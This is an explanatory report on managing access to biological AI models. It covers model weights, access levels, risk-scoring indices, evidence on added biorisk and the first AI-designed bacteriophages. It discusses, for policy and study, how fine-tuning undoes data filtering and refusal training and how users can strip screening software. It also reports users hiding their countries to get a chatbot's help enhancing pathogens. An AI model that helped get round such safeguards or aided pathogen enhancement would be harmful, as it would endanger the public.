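# Weighing risk and benefit to decide how far access to a biological AI model should be managed

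## What is managed access to a biological AI model?

A biological AI model is an AI model trained on biological data to make biological predictions or designs. Researchers use these models to predict protein shapes, propose new drugs and interpret genomes. Most pose little danger, but a minority could help someone make a pathogen or toxin more harmful. For these, some biosecurity specialists recommend managed access, which means letting only users who meet stated conditions use all or part of a model.

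Managed access has precedents in biology. Carter and Butchello (2026), in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, point out that people who want human genome data generally have to meet strict criteria. GISAID, a database of influenza and coronavirus sequences, asks users to register with an institutional email address and accept its terms. Applying managed access to trained models is new. A trained model can produce designs that appear in no database, and anyone who has a copy can alter it.

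### What the models do

AlphaFold 3, from Google DeepMind, is a structure predictor. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. RFdiffusion is a protein designer. The user specifies a target, and the model generates a new protein meant to bind to it. According to *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), a review of the field by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, proteins designed with RFdiffusion have bound their targets about as tightly as antibodies used as drugs. Evo, from the Arc Institute, Stanford University and the company Together AI, is a genome model. It makes predictions about DNA, RNA and proteins for many purposes, while AlphaFold 3 and RFdiffusion have narrower uses.

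A chatbot learns mainly from text and answers in text, whereas a biological model typically takes in a sequence or a structure and returns another sequence, another structure or a score. That output means little to someone without the training to interpret it. Biological models are also small. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (February 2026) surveys 1,196 models released since September 2024. Most have between tens of millions and a few billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and the largest training runs in biology use about a hundredth of the computing power behind leading chatbots. Small models can still be capable, since purpose-built tools outperform large general biological models on specific tasks, according to NTI.

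Universities produce most of the biological AI models that Epoch AI found, whereas large companies make the leading chatbots. The person who would have to run an access scheme is therefore often an academic with a small research group and a grant that will soon end.

The line between general-purpose AI and specialised biological tools is getting less clear. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with advisers from more than 30 countries, describes general-purpose AI agents that can now operate specialised biological tools for a user. Someone who could not run a protein designer directly may be able to ask for what they want in ordinary language. It is unclear how much this adds to the danger, and the report found little research on it.

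The reason to restrict any of these models is that some are dual-use, meaning they can be used both for benefit and for deliberate harm. Carter and Butchello give the example of tools that predict how deadly an emerging virus is or how readily it spreads. Vaccine developers want that information, but someone trying to design a more harmful variant might want it too. The developer of such a tool cannot remove the dangerous function and keep the useful one, because they are the same function.

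### The parts of a model

A model has three separable parts, and a developer can release any of them without the others.

The code sets out the model's architecture and algorithms. The code alone lets other scientists examine the method, which may be enough for a journal's reviewers, but the model can't make predictions until someone trains it.

The training data are the sequences, structures or measurements from which the model learned. Anyone with the code, the data, enough skill and enough computing power can train a model that performs as well as the original. Carter and Butchello observe that a developer who publishes the code and data can still limit access by withholding the weights if training costs more than most people can pay. Many biological models cost less than that to train. Epoch AI could estimate training costs for only a few, which ranged from roughly one day on a single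 AI chip to many millions of dollars. For the cheapest models, withholding only the weights restricts access very little. If the developer controls data that nobody else has, it also controls who can rebuild the model.

The model weights are the numbers learned in training, and together with the code they make up the working model. A person who downloads them can run the model in private as often as they like, copy it for others and change it. People usually change a model by fine-tuning it, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of data to alter or sharpen what it does. Fine-tuning is common in the field. Epoch AI counted 253 models, about one in five, that developers had fine-tuned from an existing one. Of these, 58 started from a single family, ESM-2, which was trained on millions of protein sequences. Restricting a widely used base model would therefore affect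 many projects beyond the developer's own.

### The range of access levels

An access level is a point on the range from full public release to no outside use. Five levels cover most of the ways developers handle access.

| Access level | What an outside user gets | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Full open release | Code, data and weights, free for anyone to download | Almost nothing beyond the terms of an open licence |
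| Weights under licence to vetted users | The working model, on the user's own computers | The choice of recipients and a legal claim against anyone who breaks the terms, but no view of how they use the model |
| Hosted access with monitoring | Results from a model on the developer's or a platform's computers | The weights, a record of use, and the power to refuse a request or close an account |
| Collaborators only | Use within a joint project | The same control, plus a say over each project |
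| No outside use | At most a published description | Everything |

The table is simplified. A release is "open-weight" if anyone can download the weights, even if the developer withholds the training data, so there are several degrees of openness above the second row. Hosted access also varies. It usually works through an application programming interface (API), which lets a user's software send requests and receive results without access to the weights. Some APIs allow fine-tuning, while others allow only simple queries. Carter, Wheeler and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guardrails for AI Biodesign Tools*, also describe settings such as a virtual machine, where the user works inside an environment that the host controls.

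An access level combines two choices, how much of the model to provide and to whom. Deciding who gets access calls for a legitimacy check, which verifies who a user is, where they work and why they need the model. In NTI's framework, both choices vary with the model's risk level. Developers can also offer the same model at more than one access level. For example, Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3 through its servers, but gives the weights only to people with an academic or other noncommercial affiliation.

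A hosted model can have as many users as one with open weights, or more. A biologist who cannot program or has no suitable computer can do little with open weights and may be better served by a well-made web interface. Carter and colleagues suggest that many users need only a model's outputs and that a handful of developers need the deepest access. If so, the model's developer could keep the weights private and still meet most of the demand. The host can also watch for unusual activity, such as a sudden rise in one user's queries, and investigate it.

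The drawback is that whoever hosts a model has to pay for the computers that run it, and academic groups get little or no support for a project once it is finished. Open release is cheap, and it keeps a tool available after the funding stops and the people who built it have left. An academic may therefore post the weights as much to keep the tool available as on principle.

### Why open release is different

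A developer can open up a restricted model at any time, but once people have downloaded the weights, no one can recall the copies. A hosting site can take a model down, and Bengio and colleagues think this is a real obstacle for casual misusers, but a determined person can find a copy that someone saved or posted elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version. A mistaken open release is therefore permanent, whereas an excessive restriction holds back research only until someone lifts it. Restricted weights can also leak or be stolen, so restricting access lowers the chance of permanent spread but does not remove it.

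Open release also weakens most other protections, because anyone who has the model's weights and code can tamper with its safeguards undisturbed. A user who runs the model privately can leave out software that screens requests or results, since that software is separate from the model. Training a model to refuse certain requests changes its weights, and further training can undo the effect.

The more promising method is to leave hazardous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason that open release is acceptable. The accompanying study, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026), weakens that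 argument. It found that filtering out viral proteins made models clearly worse at tasks involving them, but that modest fine-tuning by someone with the relevant data undid the effect. Filtering still raises the effort and skill that misuse requires, but it does not make releasing the weights equivalent to hosted access, where the safeguards stay on the host's computers and users cannot remove them.

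Carter and Butchello treat managed access as the foundation for other measures because monitoring and screening work reliably only while someone other than the user controls the model.

### Who decides

The developer usually makes the first decision about access, and often the only one. Funders and journals mostly encourage openness, because other scientists need to check, reproduce and build on results. Many funders and publishers have written that expectation into their rules. Hosting platforms such as Hugging Face, where developers share AI models, let a developer require users to log in, give contact details and accept a licence before downloading anything.

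Governments could set binding rules. In the United States, much of this was still only advice in August 2026, when *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) recommended a federal framework for advanced AI models above set thresholds of computing power and biological capability, and tighter access controls on high-risk biological data.

### How things stand

Few biological AI models have safeguards. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 375 biological AI tools in which only 3% had any safeguard. An earlier count by Villalobos and Atanasov, in *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, found safeguards in fewer than 3% of some 360 models in 2025, even though it counted data filtering, risk evaluations, refusals and access controls. Epoch AI's larger 2026 survey found safeguards in 3.2% of models, but its sample includes the large language models behind the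 leading chatbots, nearly all of which have safeguards. Without those language models, the share falls to 1.4%, or fewer than twenty models.

It is easy to read too much into these numbers. Most models are closer to one that predicts whether two harmless proteins will interact, which needs no safeguard, than to anything dangerous. The surveys also rely on what developers have documented, and they largely miss the models that drug companies keep in-house. It may be more worrying that only 3% of the models in the Epoch AI survey had a documented risk assessment or a test for dangerous capabilities before release. For nearly all the others, there is no public evidence that anyone checked whether a safeguard was needed.

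Sources differ on how open the field is. Bengio and colleagues describe most biological AI tools as open-weight, and AISI calls open-weight release typical. But Epoch AI's survey found open weights for only about 23% of models, compared with 58% for code to run the model and 46% for training data. The survey's method may explain part of the gap, because a language model extracted most of its entries from published papers, which may not mention weights posted online. The sources agree that restricted access is unusual, and only 3.8% of the models in the survey were available solely through an API.

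The decision is what level of access to allow for a particular model without knowing who will use it or what they will do. Wider access helps more researchers, including many the developer will never hear of. Tighter access lowers the chance that the model contributes to deliberate harm, but only to the extent that the model adds to what other models, publications and methods already make possible. This added risk is called marginal risk, and it can be misleading because many small additions may add up to a large one. The drawbacks of restriction are fairly predictable and affect many people, while the harm from misuse is uncertain, probably rare and possibly enormous, and giving too much access cannot be reversed. Whoever decides needs a way to estimate and compare both sides, and to turn the result into a rule that a small laboratory can carry out.

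## How is a model's potential for misuse scored?

To match access to a model to its danger, a developer first needs to estimate what the model could contribute to deliberate harm. Webster and colleagues tried to score this across the whole field in the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe, a research institute, published the index in September 2025. Zakaria (2026) summarises the method and results in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*.

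The index ranks tools by how urgently they need closer examination, such as computational tests or attempts by experts to draw out harmful results. A bad score is a reason to test a tool, and a tool can receive one before anyone has tested it.

### From 1,131 tools to 57

Webster and colleagues began by dividing the field into eight categories:

- protein engineering
- small biomolecule design
- viral vector design (vectors are modified viruses that carry genes into cells, for example in gene therapy)
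- genetic modification and genome design
- pathogen property prediction
- host–pathogen interaction prediction
- immune system modelling and vaccine design
- experimental design, simulation and automation

Different kinds of tools would contribute to harm in different ways, so which capabilities count as worrying depends on the kind of tool. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, which proposes reviewing models before anyone builds them.

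Webster and colleagues gathered 890 tools from a search of the scientific literature, 196 more from experts and 45 from a targeted search, for a total of 1,131. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) gives the total as 1,107, a difference too small to matter here. Webster and colleagues then shortlisted 367 tools that might have frontier capabilities, meaning they might be among the most capable of their kind.

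They assessed 57 of the 367 tools. They chose these deliberately, rather than at random, to get a small set of frontier tools that covered different tasks, model designs and misuse-relevant capabilities.

### The scores

Webster and colleagues scored each of the 57 tools for misuse-relevant capability, maturity and availability. According to Hanke and colleagues, the capability scale runs from "very low" to "critical", and a tool's score depends partly on which property of a pathogen it could help change. Maturity is how far a tool has developed from a demonstration in a paper towards something that works reliably. Availability is how easily an outsider can get and run the tool, which depends largely on whether the developer has released the code, data and weights.

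A composite score then puts each tool in one of three groups. The index recommends action for Red tools, suggests considering action for Amber tools, and says the rest need no immediate action. NTI's framework has four risk levels.

Suppose a university group builds a model called WashStable, which predicts how well the enzymes in laundry detergent survive hot water.

| What the assessor asks | Answer for WashStable |
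|---|---|
| Which category does it belong to? | Protein engineering |
| Could it help make a pathogen or toxin more harmful? | Very low: it predicts only the heat resistance of detergent enzymes |
| How mature is it? | High: several companies use it and trust the results |
| How available is it? | High: anyone can download the code, data and weights |
| What is the overall result? | No immediate action |

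The overall result depends on how the assessor combines the scores, and Zakaria presents the index's composite score without a formula. Suppose, for illustration, that each score ran from 1 to 5. Adding them would give WashStable 1 + 5 + 5 = 11, while a model with critical capability that existed only as a rough prototype on its developer's own computers would get 5 + 1 + 1 = 7. Multiplying them would give WashStable 25 and the prototype 5. Either way, the detergent model would look more dangerous. In a workable rule, capability has to limit the total, so that a harmless tool still counts as harmless when it is reliable and popular.

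Availability is also hard to use in setting an access level, because it depends on the level chosen. The prototype scores low on availability, but that is no reason to publish it. A developer can avoid this problem by scoring the model at each access level under consideration. WashStable would score the same at every level, so restricting it would achieve nothing. Hanke and colleagues similarly suggest that reviewers raise a model's risk score if its developers intend to release it more openly, and lower the score if they plan safeguards.

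### What the index found

Of the 57 tools, 13 scored Red, 15 scored Amber and 29 needed no immediate action. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, which describes a planned successor with continuous updates, defines Red as high concern and Amber as needing case-by-case follow-up. The worrying functions of some Red tools include predicting mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.

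Eight of the 13 Red tools (61.5%) were fully open source. Chan and colleagues add that 82.5% of the 57 tools had at least one open component, and that there was no correlation in the index between a tool's misuse-relevant capability and its accessibility. A sample of 57 could easily miss a weak relationship, but if developers had been matching access to danger, the more dangerous tools should have been noticeably harder to get. The result fits with Epoch AI's finding that very few developers document a risk assessment before release. A Red score comes too late to change the decision to release the eight open tools, but it can still inform decisions about later versions.

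Webster and colleagues rated 13 of the 57 tools they assessed as Red, or 23%. Those 57 came from the most advanced end of the field, so the share among all biological AI tools is probably much lower, though the exact share can't be calculated from the index. The 13 Red tools are about 1% of the full 1,131, but that is a minimum, because 1,074 of those tools have no score. Some of the 310 tools that were shortlisted but not assessed might also be Red. Hanke and colleagues cite the index to support their view that most biological AI models so far pose no substantial risk.

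The results also become outdated quickly. Most of the 57 tools had appeared in the 18 months before the research, so a set of frontier tools chosen today would probably be quite different.

### Why the tools have no names

The index does not name the 57 tools, so readers cannot tell which ones scored Red. Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues (2026) therefore had to make a substitute list when they tried to work out, in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*, which American and British rules apply to the tools that the index covers. They studied protein engineering because it had the most tools in need of immediate action. Their list, made from Epoch AI's data, has 42 models from US institutions and 11 from British ones. They acknowledge that it omits some influential protein models, including ESM-2.

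Secrecy also prevents outside researchers from rescoring the same tools to see whether they get the same results, and developers from looking up a similar model for comparison. Developers can apply the index's scoring rubrics themselves, and Webster and colleagues recommend that they and their funders do so before a project begins. But Hanke and colleagues note that the rubrics were meant for finished tools, and that their use at the planning stage is still unexplored.

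Manlangit and colleagues interpret the omission of the names as a deliberate attempt to avoid an information hazard, which is true information that could help someone do harm. With a list of Red tools, a would-be attacker would know which of more than a thousand tools to try first, and could download most of the listed tools for free.

This is a good argument against a public list, but it does not rule out letting a few trusted reviewers see the names and check the scores in confidence. RAND plans to publish only high-level summaries from the successor project and to reserve more detailed assessments for trusted government users, so independent academics would still have to accept much of the scoring without checking it.

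### Which capabilities to look for

Before scoring a model's capabilities, an assessor must decide which ones matter. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) start from the long debate about dangerous laboratory research. They take the experimental outcomes that call for a risk assessment under a 2024 US policy and, for each one, give examples of what an AI model might do to help bring it about.

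Nine of the outcomes concern pathogens and toxins in general. They include making a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent (able to cause worse disease), harder to detect or more resistant to treatment. Another four concern pathogens that could cause a pandemic, and Pannu and colleagues want evaluators to prioritise these. They reason that a toxin or a disease that does not spread between people can do terrible harm but is self-limiting, whereas a pandemic can keep growing. When they wrote in 2025, most of the capabilities were still emerging, and scientists had fully realised and validated only one of the examples.

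Pannu and colleagues argue against relying on an official list of pathogens to judge a model's potential for misuse, because modern biotechnology can take parts from one organism and use them to give another a new trait. A model could therefore contribute to something dangerous without involving a listed pathogen. They also worry that a list gives false reassurance and makes people less alert to new dangers. A list would, however, be simpler to apply because it draws a clear line.

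The drawback of this flexibility is that capabilities are harder to judge than names on a list. Pannu and colleagues want standard tests, with thresholds that evaluators set in advance and link to particular restrictions. Such tests are difficult to design. An evaluator can test a chatbot with a bank of questions, but a genome model needs computational tasks. Chan and colleagues warn that a model can pass some of these tasks by using simple statistical features, such as sequence length, so a high score may be weak evidence that it has learned the underlying biology.

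Laboratory testing would be more convincing than computer predictions, since a design that looks good on a computer may not work. But making a dangerous design to test it would itself be dangerous. Evaluators can test a harmless stand-in instead, though they then need evidence that success with the stand-in predicts success with the dangerous design.

Until better tests exist, scoring depends heavily on expert judgement. Hanke and colleagues point out that even experts apply terms such as "reasonably anticipated" differently, and recommend reference examples for the scoring criteria, training for reviewers, and at least two independent reviewers for each case.

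They also describe several things that should raise a model's score:

- It has more than one worrying capability.
- It works across many pathogens.
- It is likely to perform as its developers hope.
- Someone could easily add a worrying capability by fine-tuning it.
- It is likely to outperform the models that people can already get.
- Its developers trained it on sensitive data that nobody else has.

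Exclusive data matter because they raise the marginal risk of releasing the model.

### Severity and skill

The RAND report *Developing a Risk-Scoring Tool for Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Design* (Williams, Del Castello and colleagues, 2026) focuses on viruses. Its tool scores how severe a modification would be and how much skill someone using the model would need to achieve it. Hanke and colleagues list the five kinds of change that the report highlights: a change in which hosts or tissues a virus infects, faster genome replication, evasion of immunity or medical countermeasures, greater stability in the environment, and increased transmission.

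Skill matters because it limits how many people can use a capability. Two models might have identical capability scores and could contribute to equally severe modifications. But if only an experienced virologist could act on the first model's results, while a recent biology graduate could use the second's, the second model puts the capability within reach of far more people.

A tool can also make the worst possible outcome more severe without making anything easier for beginners. *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, argues that some biological tools could advance the scientific frontier and so make deadlier attacks possible. A single total for severity and skill would hide whether a tool makes attacks more severe or reduces the skill they require, which matters when a developer decides who gets access. Checking qualifications keeps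 out beginners but does little to stop an expert with bad intentions. For a tool that mainly helps experts, the developer needs to know why a person wants it and may also want to monitor how they use it.

AI agents can reduce the skill needed to use a biological tool, even if the tool doesn't change. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents based on large language models and found that they could carry out initial interactions with biological tools. An assessor who scores the skill a tool requires would therefore have to revisit the score as agents improve.

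### From capability to risk

A capability score, even a perfect one, does not measure how likely someone is to use a model to cause harm. Chan and colleagues explain that this likelihood also depends on who the users are, what they intend, how much they know, what laboratory tools and materials they can get, and which safeguards are in place. To cause harm, someone must turn a design on a computer into a working biological agent, which takes practical skills that are hard to learn from written instructions.

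The same model can therefore pose different risks depending on who uses it. Chan and colleagues expect people acting alone to get information and help with problems from a model, but to remain limited by their own laboratory skills. An organised group can pool its members' skills and equipment, so it can do more with the same information. An insider at a laboratory may already have passed the checks meant to keep misusers out. A state programme starts with so much expertise that a model may add relatively little, but even a small improvement could matter when the programme has specialist staff and advanced facilities.

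Chan and colleagues sort biological AI capabilities into risk tiers. They rate protein design as a moderate risk by itself, and a higher one if the user can also order synthetic DNA or have an automated laboratory carry out the work. They describe the tiers as a rough guide for policy and do not claim to have validated them as a scoring system.

GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* goes further and breaks the path to harm into stages, using a model with six parameters. In simplified form, the calculation looks like this:

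expected deaths = number of capable actors with intent × chance of technical success × chance of operational success × chance that an attack becomes an epidemic × deaths in such an epidemic

Suppose an AI model raises the chance of technical success from 1% to 2% (these numbers are invented) and changes nothing else. Expected deaths would double. If better screening of DNA orders then halved that chance, expected deaths would return to their original level, even though the model would be as capable as before. A model that helps with a step at which hardly anyone fails would make almost no difference to expected deaths, however well it scored on a test of that step.

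Nobody knows most of these numbers with any precision. Some of the events have never happened, so GovAI relies on past cases of bioterrorism, comparisons with other fields, a forecasting survey and interviews with experts.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) requires any claim that AI increases biological risk to have a sound threat model, meaning an account of how the harm would occur, and a robust method for testing it. A capability score provides only part of this. Zakaria recommends adding threat modelling and a cost-benefit analysis to future versions of the index.

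Capability scores are more reliable for comparing models than for measuring how dangerous a model is. Whichever model a developer releases, about the same number of people want to cause biological harm, and they have access to much the same laboratories. So if two models are otherwise equally useful to the same people, the one with greater misuse-relevant capability is probably riskier. But the developer can't tell from this ranking whether either model is dangerous enough to justify denying legitimate researchers access.

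## What is known about the danger current models add?

Direct evidence about the danger is scarce. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by an expert committee of the US National Academies, examines the biosecurity risks of biological AI models. The committee found very few studies of them; most published assessments dealt with general chatbots. It therefore focused on what the models can design and what someone would still have to do afterwards. It did not attempt a formal risk assessment.

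### What current tools can design

The committee considered three tasks: designing a single molecule such as a protein or toxin, changing an existing pathogen to make it more harmful, and designing a new virus.

Models can already design single molecules, and the tools that produce useful proteins can also redesign known toxins. The National Academies committee expected any harm from a toxin to stay local.

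Models are much less reliable at predicting how to make a pathogen more harmful. Some can predict a particular trait, such as whether antibodies will still recognise a virus. But how severe a disease is and how easily it spreads depend on how many parts of the pathogen interact with each other and with the host, and the committee judged that current models could not capture this well. It also noted that older methods without AI can predict some of the same traits, which reduces the risk the models add.

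The committee concluded that no available tool could design a new virus from scratch, and it knew of no dataset that could train a model to do so. It thought this capability, if developed, would add more to pandemic risk than either of the other two.

Much of the difference comes from a shortage of data. AlphaFold was trained on about 200,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over decades. Scientists have plenty of virus sequences but few measurements of what those sequences do. GISAID, for example, held more than 15 million sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, and scientists had measured the relevant properties for only a small fraction of them. A large new dataset could therefore suddenly make the committee's findings out of date, which is one reason some specialists want to restrict certain data as well as models.

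### Why building and testing remain the bottleneck

The committee found that people who use biological AI models still have to make and test their designs, which takes a laboratory, equipment and repeated experiments. The Congressional Research Service likewise told American lawmakers in *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026, updated in November) that an AI-generated design may be neither viable nor dangerous.

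Designing a virus with a model can still take a lot of work, as gene therapy shows. Gene therapy developers have better data on the harmless viruses they use as vectors than on almost any other viruses. Even so, the committee found that developers could not simply ask a model for a virus that reaches a chosen tissue. They had to generate many candidates and narrow them down over several rounds of testing.

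AI can, however, reduce the number of designs that someone has to test. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) reports that about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a target worked in 2022, and that the best methods had raised this to about half by 2025. To get five working proteins, a team would have needed to test roughly 5,000 designs in 2022 but only about ten in 2025. Even if each test is as hard as before, a small team can run ten.

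A protein is far simpler than a virus, so these success rates don't apply to viruses. Until recently, nobody had a comparable figure for a whole viral genome.

### The first AI-designed viruses

In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used the Evo models to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. *Science* published the work in August 2026 as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models* (King, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026).

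The team started from ΦX174, a natural phage with only 11 genes that biologists have studied for decades. They generated and evaluated thousands of candidate genomes on a computer, then made the most promising ones and tested them in a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. According to the Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025), 16 of the 285 designs they tested produced working phages, a success rate of 5.6%.

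Each of the 16 designed phages differed from its closest natural relative by between 67 and 392 mutations. The most unusual was about 93% similar to its closest known relative, which is different enough to count as a new species under some guidelines. A mixture of the designed phages also infected bacteria that had become resistant to ΦX174, while a similar mixture of natural phages failed. This could help treat infections that no longer respond to antibiotics. The successful phages were only partly the models' work, because they had combined parts of two or three designs and picked up further mutations while growing in the laboratory.

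The experiment also took a lot of human expertise. The researchers chose the template and trained the models further on nearly 15,000 related genomes. None of six standard programs could find all of ΦX174's genes, so the researchers wrote their own software to check the candidates. They also had to develop a faster way to test hundreds of phages. But the paper has only eight authors, so the project was smaller than a national programme.

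Designing working phages does not show that the same models could design a virus dangerous to people. King and colleagues started from a template genome that was small, safe and unusually well understood, and they distinguish their method from designing a genome without a template. They could also tell within hours whether a design worked by checking whether the bacteria stopped growing. Testing whether a virus would cause disease in people and spread between them is harder and less safe. A virus that can replicate is also not necessarily dangerous. Even among the 16 phages, how natural a genome looked did not predict how well the phage competed with the others.

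Larger genomes would be harder too. CAS, a scientific information service, notes that as genomes get longer, the number of designs to build and screen rises much faster than the cost of running the model. *From prompts to genomes* (2026) points out that a sequence that a model rates as realistic can still fail, because a virus also has to fit its host and package its genome correctly.

The experiment also does not show that AI models will remain unable to design human viruses. The National Academies committee had recommended that US agencies agree in advance which developments should trigger a new assessment, and one of its examples was a model that could predictably generate a new virus able to replicate. A method that succeeds 5.6% of the time is hardly predictable, but the result came within months of the committee's report. In Pappas's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What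 could go wrong?*, the legal scholar Doni Bloomfield urges great caution about extending the work to viruses that infect more complex life.

Evo's developers had tried to prevent that use by excluding viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data. The Arc Institute describes this as a built-in constraint that stops Evo from generating human viral sequences. However, excluding pathogen data has not proved a lasting safeguard for models with open weights.

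### The gap between benchmarks and real-world risk

Experiments like this one are slow and expensive, so evaluators mostly rely on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) reviews hundreds of papers to examine what benchmarks measure and how far their results are from an estimate of real-world risk.

A benchmark might show that a model can answer difficult questions about laboratory work, but that is far from showing how much risk the model adds. To estimate that risk, an assessor would also need to know whether the answers help real people, whether those people then succeed in a laboratory, and whether they could have done so without the model. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examined the tests that eight AI companies used for their chatbots. Even the benchmarks designed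 to capture practical laboratory skill almost always left out many real-world complications.

Benchmarks also become less useful once every leading model gets nearly every question right, because the scores no longer show which model is more capable or whether a new one is an advance. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, investigated this with item response theory, a statistical method that jointly estimates each question's difficulty and each test-taker's ability. They found that many tasks were uninformative and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real-world risk. This is a reason to take the progress seriously, but the link between those tasks and actual harm is still theoretical.

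Nearly all of this work concerns chatbots, and little of it measures what specialised biological models can do. A catalogue can list a model's size, availability and any safeguards, but not what the model would enable someone to do. In 2026, some researchers called for experiments on the biological models themselves, arguing that the results could change which protections make sense.

One open question is how far a model's abilities extend beyond its training data. Allison Berke of RAND asks, in the article by Pappas, whether a model would need data on a particular kind of virus to reproduce a dangerous virus of that kind, or could do so from viral genomes in general. Controlling a few datasets might achieve a lot if models need the specific data, but would achieve much less if they can extrapolate. Some of the experiments that could settle this would be hazardous to publish, so the public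 evidence may remain limited even if the research goes ahead.

Evidence of actual misuse is just as hard to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its chatbot, Claude, for help enhancing pathogens or toxins. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic described the users as working scientists and did not claim they meant harm. The cases show that people will get around access restrictions, but not that a model helped anyone cause an outbreak.

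### How experts read the evidence

Some experts think the added danger is small. Kaelber describes the view that designing viruses is so hard that AI adds nothing to what the best scientists can do, and that an attacker would need an impractical number of those scientists. Kaelber names Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, who both know AI and have worked on synthetic virus design, among those who dismiss the threat. Belshaw's *AI-engineered superviruses probably aren't going to kill us all any time soon* also relies on Wilke's experience to make the sceptical case.

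Another reason not to overstate the danger of the phage experiment, according to Ball in *AI is designing viruses*, is that an attacker could usually do more damage with crude methods than with an elaborate new design. If so, a model that designs new viruses adds little to the danger, because few attackers would choose to use it. Ball still warns against complacency and reports that two biosecurity specialists, Tom Inglesby and Moritz Hanke, think the governance needed to steer this work safely does not yet exist.

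*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* made a related complaint in 2024, that the danger is poorly defined, and called for sound threat models and robust tests. It also recommended that policymakers focus on models built or adapted for biology, not on all general-purpose AI. Its standard of proof is still a good one, but its description of the technology is out of date. Since then, AI-written genomes have produced working viruses, and far more protein designs succeed. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released general-purpose models in 2025 with extra safeguards because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices who wanted to develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out such help is weaker evidence than showing that the models provide it, but the companies thought it enough to justify precautions.

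Others expect models to cross dangerous thresholds soon. In *Newly created viruses are a warning*, Guerra (2026), who works at RAND, wants governments to build several layers of defence before the capabilities become undeniable. Guerra says in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* that capabilities are advancing very fast but that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed". Berke, also at RAND, is unsure how long that will last, because early signs of an ability to design viruses might precede the full ability by a year or by six months, and nobody has a good way to tell.

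Kaelber takes a position between the two, arguing that AI tools already outperform experts at certain design tasks, enough to let moderately skilled people change some properties of existing viruses. Kaelber adds that the tools can't invent a virus from nothing or replace the materials and equipment needed to make one. This view is still more worrying than the National Academies' 2025 assessment.

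The two sides therefore disagree less about today's models than about how quickly things will change. The sceptics expect biological complexity and laboratory work to remain serious obstacles. The more worried side points to rising success rates, automated laboratories and AI agents. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) predicts that such agents will coordinate several biological tools at once. The worried side has the better argument about the direction of change, since each of these trends reduces the work left for people, but nobody has shown how close these trends bring an attacker to success.

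### What the evidence supports in an access decision

The evidence is good enough to leave most models unrestricted. It also gives little reason to restrict every protein-design model for fear of a pandemic, because designing a protein is much easier than designing a pathogen that spreads.

There is more reason for caution with a model that predicts how changes to a human virus would affect its spread or severity, especially if the developer trained it on measurements that earlier models lacked. The National Academies committee based much of its reassurance on the absence of such data, so its findings do not cover a model trained on them. The developer would need to test that model before relying on general claims about what current tools can't do.

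No one can use this evidence to calculate the probability that a particular release will lead to an attack. The absence of known attacks does not show that the probability is negligible, since the most capable models are new and attacks of this kind are rare. Policymakers therefore face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma," in which acting early may entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected.

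The dilemma is worse for open weights because the danger can grow after release. Suppose a model's designs work once in a thousand attempts, and testing a thousand designs costs more than any small group can pay. Releasing the weights may then add very little danger. If automated laboratories later make testing a hundred times cheaper, the same model becomes much more useful to an attacker, and the developer can't take it back. A developer who releases weights because testing is expensive is relying on testing to stay expensive for as long as copies of the model exist.

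## What do different research communities need from a model?

The same access level can stop one group's research and barely affect another's, depending on what each group needs from the model. A scientist who builds new models from old ones may need the weights, but a biologist who wants to know the shape of one protein needs only the model's prediction.

The table is a rough guide to seven groups. It leaves out "no outside use", which serves none of them.

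| Community | What they need | Open release | Weights under licence | Hosted access | Collaborators only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method developers | Weights and code, often training data | Good | Good if they may share what they build | Poor unless the host allows fine-tuning | Partners only |
| Laboratory biologists | Outputs | Good for those who can run the model | Same, with a wait for approval | Often the best option | Reaches very few |
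| Peer reviewers and replicators | Code and weights in a fixed version, details of the data | Good | Good if approval is quick | Partial: they can test results but not inspect the model | Poor |
| Biosecurity researchers | Weights to test tampering, hosted access to test the host's safeguards | Good | Good | Partial | Good for invited testers |
| Companies with confidential designs | Private use and commercial rights | Good if the licence allows commercial use | Same | Poor if the host can see their designs | Possible under contract |
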